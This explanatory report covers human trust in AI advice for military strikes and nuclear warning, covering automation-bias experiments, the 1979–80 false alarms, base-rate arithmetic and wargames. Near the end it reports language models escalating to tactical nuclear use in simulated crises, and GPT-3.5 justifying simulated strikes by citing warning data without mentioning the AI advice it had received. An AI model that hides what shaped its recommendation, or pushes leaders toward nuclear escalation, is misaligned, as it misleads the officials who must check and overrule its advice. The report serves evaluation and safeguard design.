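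This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will always defer to a machine. But a lower approval rate indicates algorithm aversion only if the AI's information deserved as much trust as the human officers'. If a strike was unjustified, the participants who refused it were right to do so, whatever their reason. People can also trust AI less than a colleague and still trust both too much. To measure automation bias, researchers would need to present strikes with known errors and count how often participants approved them.

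The effect of detail calls for the same caution, because extra information may have helped participants judge the strikes better or just made the AI more persuasive. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that some explanations make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

The Israeli results do not refute the accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza. Those accounts describe officers under pressure to produce targets, while participants in an experiment face no quota and know researchers are studying them. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations and calls for research on the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

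### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed American officers' opinions instead of testing their decisions. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read nine descriptions of military AI systems in an imaginary war against a major power. Nine features varied randomly across the descriptions, including the system's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and effect on casualties. Officers rated their trust in each system, and Lushenko converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

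Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence, at 0.68, than for carrying out strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control and when international rules governed its use. When officers saw the same description twice, their two answers matched 87% of the time.

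These preferences are reasonable, and this is one of the few surveys to reach the officers from whom the United States will draw its generals and admirals. But stated trust predicts behaviour poorly, and none of the officers had to find an error. Public surveys have the same limit. One of them, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), found that people in nine countries were least supportive of fully autonomous lethal force.

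### Do people and AI do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from outside the military. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text.

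The result also depended on whether the people or the AI were more accurate. Adding the AI tended to help when people were more accurate, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's alone, probably because people overruled it when it was right. These experiments predate current AI models, so the average is weak evidence of how a particular headquarters would perform today. Comparing the accuracy of people and AI is still useful, because an AI that improves faster than its users can overtake them.

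The robot experiment shows that people can also lose accuracy by working with a less accurate partner. Participants alone were right 72% of the time, and the robot's random advice would have been right about half the time. Participants with the robot were right about 63% of the time, averaged over the trials in which it agreed and disagreed with them. Nothing in the experiment allowed them to find out that the robot was making them less accurate.

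The military studies add little evidence on whether accurate AI improves decisions. The aircraft and robot experiments used random advice by design, so they could measure how much the advice influenced people but not how much an accurate system would help. In the Rafale simulator trial described earlier, pilots did better with AI, but the trial did not test how they would respond to planted errors.

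### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | How far they could check the AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Against a guide, with features partly or fully hidden | Changed 16–25% of answers after AI advice, depending on AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | Against a guide, in the easier rounds | Followed about 8% (cadets) and 18% (civilians) of wrong AI advice |
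| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people in the first experiment | Only from memory | Reversed 58% of the answers that the robot disputed |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | By watching the video | Labels had no detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Better when they received more detail | Approved strikes less readily on AI information than on human information |

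How easily people could check the advice explains part of the pattern. Participants who relied on memory abandoned about 53% of their right answers when the robot disputed them. By the earlier estimates, civilians who could consult a guide abandoned about 35%, and cadets about 10%. The robot had no detectable influence on trainees watching the video. But in Skitka's flight simulator, students followed about 65% of wrong instructions even though accurate instruments were in front of them. The students had several tasks to do at once, while the cadets had only one.

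Cadets and civilians also got different results on the same aircraft task, but military status may not explain the difference, because the cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. However, participants in the robot experiment gave way to the robot even after a reminder about killing children, although the deaths in both experiments were imaginary.

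One experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could give serving officers and civilians the same drone footage, train both groups until they were equally accurate without AI, and let half of each group replay the footage. If replay made a large difference and military service did not, the headquarters would do better to invest in giving officers access to evidence than to rely on their training to protect them.

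### Who and what remains untested

None of these experiments measured how often experienced targeting officers approved recommendations with known errors from a system they had used for months. Two of the military samples were cadets, and the war-college officers only gave opinions. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers, mid-career and senior officers, and other branches of the armed forces. Participants also made decisions alone, so the experiments did not test whether a colleague would have caught a mistake or made it easier to overlook.

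The experiments also cover a narrow range of errors. In the aircraft task, participants could change their answers only after receiving advice, so nobody could make an error of omission. The advice in the aircraft and robot tasks was wrong about half the time, a far higher error rate than a headquarters would knowingly accept. Participants received no feedback that would have shown them how often the advice was wrong, but they also had no long run of good advice to make them complacent.

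The experiments also did not test a language model's written assessments. An officer can check an aircraft's identification by comparing its wing with a picture in a guide, but to catch a false claim about a ship's cargo, the officer may have to find the original intercept and notice that it does not support the summary. The low rate at which cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft is weak evidence of whether they would catch such a claim.

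## Where AI enters nuclear warning and advice

Computers have helped warn of nuclear attack since the 1950s, when the United States began building SAGE, a network that processed air-defence radar data automatically. Such networks are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects attack and directs its nuclear forces. Newer kinds of AI could take on more of this work, from interpreting satellite data to suggesting responses. An officer who receives a wrong assessment may have to advise a president within minutes.

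### From the first sensor to the launch order

The American chain is the best documented, although much of it is secret. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how it would work during a first strike. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains the warning stages as the two senators found them while investigating a run of false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists the automated tools in use.

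An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites detect the heat of its engines soon after launch, which gives 25 to 30 minutes of warning. The northern radars of the 1960s gave about 15 minutes, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012). Waiting for radar can therefore use up half the missile's flight. The wait is worthwhile because the two sensors measure different physical effects. A reflection that resembles a rocket engine in infrared satellite data will not appear on radar as an approaching object.

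A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves far less time. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide under President Carter, took a call reporting a missile launch off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". This was probably the false alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit.

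The timings in the table are for an intercontinental missile. No official timetable is public, so several are inferences from published figures. The AI roles are public proposals, except where the table says a tool is in use.

| Step | Minutes | Automated now | What AI might do | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites in the first 5, radars from about minute 15 (inferred) | Satellites compare heat signals with those of known missiles | Share out tracking among many sensors | Whether the sensor works and another kind agrees |
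| Detection | Soon after the sensor data arrive (inferred) | Rule-based software identifies launches and their paths | Distinguish missiles from debris or sunlight | The original signal |
| Attack assessment | Under 6 in the 1979 false alarm | Software merges data; NORAD's Pathfinder, already in use, draws on over 300 sensors | Predict threats before people notice them | Whether the merged picture matches direct sensor feeds |
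| Conference | Overlaps with assessment (inferred) | Secure links connect the command posts | Pass information on faster | Whether other posts see the same attack |
| Options | Part of the president's time (inferred) | Officers use prepared plans; the role of software is not public | Simulate an enemy's reactions and suggest options | Each option's assumptions, and whether waiting is possible |
| Decision | 3 to 7, by one account | Nothing, as far as is public | Nothing; officials rule it out | The evidence for the warning, and AI's part in it |
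| Transmission | The last few (inferred) | Equipment sends coded orders by several routes | Route messages around jamming and detect tampering | Codes, which two people verify |

The estimate of three to seven minutes for the decision comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, who attributed it to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The story it appears in is disputed, but the figure gives an idea of what officials expected.

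The command posts confer in up to three stages. Duty officers hold the first conference to examine an odd signal, senior commanders join the second if a threat seems possible, and the president joins the third if the possible threat persists. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 first-stage conferences about possible threats to North America, or about eight a month. They also held 3,703 routine ones. Only four alarms reached the second stage, and none had ever reached the third. If AI filtered out most of the odd signals, officers would have fewer distractions but less practice in recognising a false alarm.

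An officer who sees only merged data can't tell whether two sensors agree or whether software has settled a disagreement between them. Hays adds that the main warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, while newer networks that may contribute data have not. He asks how officers should weigh the less reliable data.

Experts disagree about how much AI the chain already contains. Mishra and Reiner say that AI has been integral to nuclear systems for decades, but they count as AI rule-based software that always gives the same answer to the same input. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired US general Jack Shanahan finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He considers its use in nearby systems, such as intelligence and conventional weapons,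 almost certain. All three expect more AI to be added. US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it wanted to move towards adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture".

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a huge Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The data came from a simulation that had somehow entered the live system. Early reports blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

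*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers, includes Defence Secretary Harold Brown's account to Carter. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the warning did not fit the other evidence. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Brown wrote that staff conclusively judged the alarm false in under six minutes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension with the Soviet Union also made staff sceptical from the start.

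Other accounts are less reassuring. A later posting by the National Security Archive says that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack "was underway". Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered higher alert measures for nuclear forces, but *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown was defending his own department's system, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution.

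The next serious alarm began at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

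Hart and Goldwater found that officers disbelieved the warning because no sensor had detected a missile, the launches followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The apparent cause was a 46-cent chip in equipment that sent constant test messages reporting zero missiles. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. NORAD's staff had no way to see what their equipment was sending.

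Officers recognised the error within minutes, but the military response continued. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because take-off was part of the conference procedure. On 6 June, the error recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), engineers had by then installed software to recognise the error, but it did not do so immediately.

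NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the test message so it no longer resembled an attack report. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting crews. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski told Carter about another safeguard, a separate secure telephone line that would help people override a false computer warning sooner.

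Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. Auditors from GAO, which works for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both conclusions can be right, because starting bomber engines falls far short of launching missiles but could still alarm the other side. When journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert, an unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

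The senators also worried about the opposite mistake and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed erroneous data. Officers still looking for a faulty chip might have lost the few minutes they had.

### Does Petrov's decision show that people can be trusted?

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that he did not report the warning to his superiors. Petrov later said that he had reported a malfunction. He said in interviews that the system showed only five missiles, when he expected a real first strike to involve many more, and that ground radar did not confirm them. He also distrusted the system because it was new.

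Petrov also had reasons to believe the warning. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that, from 1981, the KGB's main objective was to detect any preparations for a nuclear strike. Some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike in 1983, so a warning of one would have seemed more plausible then than it does today.

Petrov's decision was right, but it is weak evidence for trusting human judgement in general. His argument about the number of missiles depended on an assumption about how the United States would attack, and a small first strike against Soviet command posts might have looked much the same. Petrov thought that a colleague in his place would have raised the alarm. An officer who dismissed every such warning would also have been right every time so far, but would be useless in a real attack. A different decision by Petrov might not have led to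 war, because his superiors could still have questioned the warning.

During the American alarms in both years, officers could compare the warning with sensors that did not depend on the faulty equipment. Petrov also looked for confirmation from radar. The American alarms suggest that such checks are a more useful safeguard than trusting whoever is on duty. A government that wants these checks has to preserve independent evidence and give officers time to consult it.

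People can also bias a computer's advice through the data they give it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in late 1983 and helped shape the decision to put Soviet nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, though nobody ordered a launch.

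### Could AI give leaders more time?

The best argument for using AI in warning is that it might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. In a few minutes, it can compare more data than people can, and American agencies are already exploring how to use it to tell real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warnings clearer and so leave time for longer conferences with more people. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and help verify arms-control agreements, but he thinks the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits.

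AI can give the president more time only by shortening another step, because it cannot slow a missile down. If staff need six minutes to assess an attack and AI cuts this to two, the president could have four more minutes. But commanders could also use those minutes to ask for a decision sooner. Strategic Command's stated aim is to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", which could lead to either result. Procedures would have to reserve the saved minutes for checking, and exercises would have to show that commanders used them that way.

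As further conditions, Hays wants designers to put resilience and backup systems ahead of speed, because faster processing could bypass the sensors needed to confirm the first signal. He also wants leaders to be able to understand the AI systems, outsiders to be able to audit them, and testers to try to deceive them.

A government can also gain time without AI, by waiting to retaliate until enemy warheads have landed. In a 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive, Odom argued against launching missiles quickly in response to electronic warnings, because the warning systems were "just not good enough". Waiting would make a false alarm much less dangerous, but the government could lose many land-based missiles in their silos, so it would have to rely more on its submarines.

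### The case for keeping AI out

One objection to AI in warning is that developers have no data from a real nuclear missile attack. They would have to train and test a model on missile tests, exercises and simulations, so it might recognise a simulated attack perfectly and misclassify a real one. It might also mistake a simulation for a real attack. In 1979, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack on their screens was a simulation, and a model trained on similar simulations might have classified it as real.

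AI could also make the sensors less independent. Hays warns that adversaries might corrupt training data or manipulate shared data. If one model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could make both appear to confirm an attack even though the sensors were working properly. Officers would then lose the comparison that exposed the earlier false alarms.

The objection to AI advice is broader, because such advice can reach nuclear planners from outside NC3. Shanahan considers language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since he wrote in 2025, but an analyst can still use one for an ordinary report without disclosing it, and that report can later feed into a nuclear assessment, much as happened with the report about the Chinese ship. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require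 explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options.

A complete ban on AI in nuclear warning and advice would be difficult to enforce, since it would have to cover translation, satellite-image analysis and other tools used far from any nuclear headquarters. It would also give up any improvement AI could bring to warning. A narrower rule could let AI add an independent check but not replace one. For example, software could flag that a reported attack follows no sensible pattern, as officers noticed in 1980, while leaving the sensor feeds visible. Even that tool could lead officers to dismiss a real but unusual attack, so evaluators would have to test it with both real and false warnings.

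### Would automated threats be more credible?

A few writers would also automate retaliation. The Soviet Union developed a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own system, based on AI, because newer weapons leave less time to respond. Such a system might reassure leaders that they could wait out a doubtful warning, but a fault in it could start a war.

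Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more convincing. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. The nuclear threats are meant to deter that action rather than a nuclear attack. In one version, Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike and keeps the final decision on whether to launch. In another, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects the NATO action. All participants also saw a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons.

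In the first experiment, 800 members of the British public put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher, and the risk of an accidental strike about 13 points higher, when the threat was automated. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether they would defy the threat.

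The third experiment tested 117 British members of parliament. They thought a nuclear strike about equally likely in both versions (39.1% with automation and 38.5% without), but were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

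The results suggest that a government could gain some bargaining power from automation. They do not show that automating a launch is wise, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend it. The threat was also unusually believable because, in the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real adversary might suspect a bluff. The threat could also backfire, since explicit nuclear threats of either kind made the public more willing to increase military spending than the vague warning did.

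### What governments have promised

In a 2022 paper for the UN, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" their decisions to use nuclear weapons. The paper does not mention AI. The 2024 White House framework used much the same wording. An early draft of the American-led political declaration on military AI contained similar language, but Shanahan points out that the final version omits nuclear weapons.

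In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such understanding between the American and Chinese leaders, but it is not binding and provides no way to check compliance. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having made commitments to limit AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

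Section 1638 of the US defence act for the 2025 financial year says, as a matter of policy, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether in the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, or the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of NC3.

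The table applies the three most specific texts to different decisions.

| Decision | US, British and French statement | Biden–Xi statement | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a nuclear launch | Covered | Covered | Covers how people carry out the order |
| Judging a missile warning | Covered if "critical to informing" a decision on use | Not covered | Not mentioned |
| Raising the alert level | Unclear | Not covered | Not mentioned |
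| Acting on intelligence about an adversary's nuclear weapons | Covered only if it informs a decision on use | Not covered | Not mentioned |

The word "informing" helps only if officials interpret it broadly and know where AI has contributed. An analyst summarising reports about mobile launchers may not know that a president will later see the conclusion. A commander who raises the alert level because of that summary is not deciding to use a nuclear weapon, and neither was the controller who ordered bomber crews to start their engines in 1980. A promise limited to the launch decision would not cover either of them.

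## Testing human judgement of nuclear warnings

Evaluators could test a duty officer at a warning centre much as they test an officer who approves strikes, by mixing false warnings with real ones and counting the mistakes. But there has never been a real nuclear missile attack, so they would have to simulate one. Nobody can check whether the screens, the other command posts and the officer's superiors would behave the same way in a real attack.

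The people whose judgement matters most are scarce. A trial of two targeting screens might need 44 officers, but a country has only one head of state. Secrecy is another obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, predicts that many of the relevant systems will be classified or cut off from outside networks, so evaluators and developers may need new arrangements to work on them. Participants in an exercise also know that a mistake won't kill millions of people. Real fear might make an officer check more or less carefully, and a trial without that fear can't show which.

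The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes another meeting, where attendees knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to add AI to nuclear command. Evaluators can still address one part of the problem with simple arithmetic. Given some assumptions, they can calculate how strongly an officer should believe a warning and compare that with how strongly the officer does believe it.

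### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The probability that an alarm means a real attack depends on both these figures and the base rate, which here is the chance of an attack on that day, as judged before the alarm sounded. An officer who overlooks the base rate might think an attack is almost certain because the system is so reliable.

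In a quiet period, that chance might be one in a million. Over a million such days, there would be about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. On the worst day of a severe crisis, the chance might be one in 1,000. Over a million such days, there would be about 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and still about 100 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms would be real.

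The general formula uses P for the chance of an attack that day, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

chance of attack, given an alarm = (P × D) ÷ [P × D + (1 − P) × F]

The same alarm from the same equipment can therefore mean a 1% or a 91% chance of attack, depending on P. No sensor measures P, so people have to estimate it from intelligence and political judgement. Two well-informed advisers might put it at one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, in which case the first would take the alarm to mean a 50% chance of attack and the second a 91% chance.

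A crisis may also raise the false-alarm rate, for instance if an adversary jams sensors or tests more missiles than usual. If false alarms came on one day in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the 91% would fall to about 50%. Even the original rate is low by historical standards. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, four American alarms reached the second stage of conferences, an average of about one every 137 days.

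Evaluators could not confirm the assumed rates by observing the system in real use. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on no more than one day in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm. To be equally confident that the system detects at least 99% of attacks, they would need it to detect about 300 simulated attacks without missing any.

### When a second sensor adds little

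Suppose that on the quiet day a second sensor with the same error rates also reports an attack. If the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons, both will give a false alarm on only one day in 100 million. The chance that the attack is real rises from about 1% to about 99%.

This jump depends heavily on the sensors being independent. The table shows what happens on the quiet day if a shared fault makes the second sensor repeat some of the first one's false alarms.

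| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of attack when both report one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 99% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

If one false alarm in 100 appears on both sensors, the chance of attack falls by half. Nobody could detect such a small overlap from experience, because at the assumed rate the first sensor would take about 2,700 years to produce 100 false alarms. Engineers have to look for its causes instead, such as a shared data link or the same software at both sites.

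An AI system that interprets both feeds could be another such cause. Merging the feeds can also hide the fact that one sensor has detected nothing. In the severe crisis, an alarm from one sensor means a 91% chance of attack, but the chance drops to about 9% if the second sensor is working and has detected nothing. An officer who sees only the words "attack likely" would not know to ask about the second sensor.

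People can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI model estimates a 91% chance of attack, and that estimate already accounts for the crisis. An officer who adjusts for the crisis again because tension is very high would end up at about 99.99%.

### What to tell operators and how to test them

Operators therefore need to know the system's false-alarm and missed-attack rates, and how engineers estimated them. They also need to know which sources share equipment or software, and what chance of attack any confidence score already assumes. An overall accuracy figure, such as 99%, provides none of this information.

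Evaluators can show officers the same alarm twice, once after a quiet week and once in a crisis, and ask each time how likely an attack is. An officer who answers 95% both times is ignoring the base rate, and one who answers 1% both times would be dangerous in a crisis. Another pair of cases could each contain two matching reports. In one case the reports would come from separate sensors, and in the other they would come through the same software. A diagram that the officer has to open would show the difference, and evaluators would record who opens it.

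Tests should also vary the number of alerts. Petrov had to judge one alarm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that a modern AI system might have shown him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. If one model produced them all from the same sensor's data, they would deserve little more weight than a single alert.

Evaluators should score an officer's estimate of the chance of attack separately from the officer's action, because a correct estimate does not settle what to do. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack is more than enough reason to call another command post, and a 91% chance still leaves a 9% chance that retaliation would start a nuclear war by mistake. An officer may also understand the evidence perfectly and still follow a procedure that sends bomber crews to their aircraft.

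### An experiment with a trusted AI adviser

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's forum summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes the experiment that comes closest to this problem. Its 113 participants worked through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, with a minute and 45 seconds for each. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

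One group had only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a specialised AI model, though Tao controlled its content. In the four practice crises, one of these groups saw only reliable assessments, while the other saw one obvious mistake, in which a low-risk situation was rated as very dangerous.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable, 31.4% launched the strike, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had seen it fail.

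These percentages fit 11 people out of 35, three out of 34 and four out of 44. The gap between the first two groups is about 23 percentage points, but with so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about five to 41 points. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

The AI's assessment was also based entirely on the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so at best it could have interpreted the same evidence better than they did. Its four successes were weak evidence of this, because an adviser that is right only 80% of the time still has about a 41% chance of being right four times in a row. Participants generally launched once they judged the risk of attack to be above about 61%. Anyone who accepted the AI's estimate of 67% would therefore have exceeded that threshold without becoming any more willing to use nuclear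 weapons.

Tao acknowledges several limits. About 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and the main result comes from a single test crisis. No group received the same assessment from a human analyst, so participants may have been deferring to advice in general rather than to a machine in particular. The fifth crisis also cannot show whether people who had seen the AI fail would have heeded a correct warning. There seems to be no published version of the thesis and no repeat of the experiment.

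The effect could be smaller in a real crisis, because leaders might take more care than survey participants and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Serving personnel may also be warier of machines, as the Israeli experiments described on Schneier on Security suggest. But the effect could also be larger, because leaders would be under far greater stress and their AI might draw on thousands of indicators that they had no time to read. They might also have come to trust it over years rather than over four short exercises.

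A better version would add the missing human adviser and a crisis in which the AI is right and the indicators are misleading. Detecting a difference between 30% and 10% takes about 59 people per group, so a trial with four groups would need about 236. Researchers could recruit that many military staff, but too few people have briefed a president on a missile warning to run the trial with them.

Tao also gave the crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited high-risk warning data as the reason and did not mention the advice.

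Both models are now old, but the result shows how a second AI can look independent when it is not. An officer who read GPT-3.5's explanation would think that two systems had examined the data separately and agreed. Tao therefore recommends running differently trained warning models in parallel, with no model receiving another's output. Evaluators could check this separation by giving one model a false assessment and seeing whether the other's answer changes.

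### What wargames add

In a wargame, players make decisions over several rounds as a crisis develops. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A single game like this can reveal a danger that planners had overlooked, but not how often it would arise. Rautenbach argues for simpler games that researchers can repeat dozens or even hundreds of times, with AI advice in some but not others.

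The largest relevant game with experts, reported in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did not make that comparison. In the game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the team had to recommend a response.

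The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate. Neither this nor the stated training of the weapon's crew had a detectable effect on the experts' choices, though with only 48 teams, the game could have missed a moderate effect. The result is still a reason to doubt that showing an error rate on a screen will change what people do, and to test whether it does.

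Language models played the same game separately, with each model simulating whole teams of players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions: 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. Evaluators who cannot recruit enough generals should therefore not assume that simulated ones are an adequate substitute, at least until someone has compared a current model's choices with those of real officers.

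In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises, with no human players. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, which a rule simulating accidents then raised to full-scale war.

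The game's rules partly explain these high rates. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that used nuclear weapons may simply have been trying to win, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would recommend to a president.

Payne's most useful finding for testers is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed. But a real missile warning always comes with a deadline, so an evaluator who tested an AI adviser only in crises without one could wrongly conclude that it was cautious.

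As Computer Weekly pointed out, Payne's study did not directly evaluate how people respond to AI in nuclear decisions. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, does not directly evaluate this either. It argues that AI advice may push leaders towards escalation, based on theory and alleged uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine. People's responses matter because aggressive advice is dangerous only if they follow it, and even cautious advice could mislead those who trust it too much.

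### A workshop on bias

The European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders, put people and AI into the same simulated crisis. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how participants played it three times. They included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. In the first round, they had ordinary intelligence and diplomatic options. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these but also warned players at points where bias might affect their decisions.

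Participants identified seven biases that matter in nuclear crises. Three concern the adversary: assuming it acts in bad faith, seeing one's own moves as defensive and identical enemy moves as aggressive, and planning for the worst case. The other four are an illusion of control, overconfidence, misreading ambiguous signals, and deference to the group or its senior members.

They also described trusting AI selectively: they welcomed its output when it agreed with them and tended to set it aside when it didn't. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. A leader who already expects an attack may accept an AI warning without checking it and then treat it as proof, which is another way to count evidence twice. Selective trust can also make leaders too relaxed. One participant thought that a low predicted chance of conflict might tempt leaders into riskier moves, so a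 trial needs cases of false reassurance as well as false alarms.

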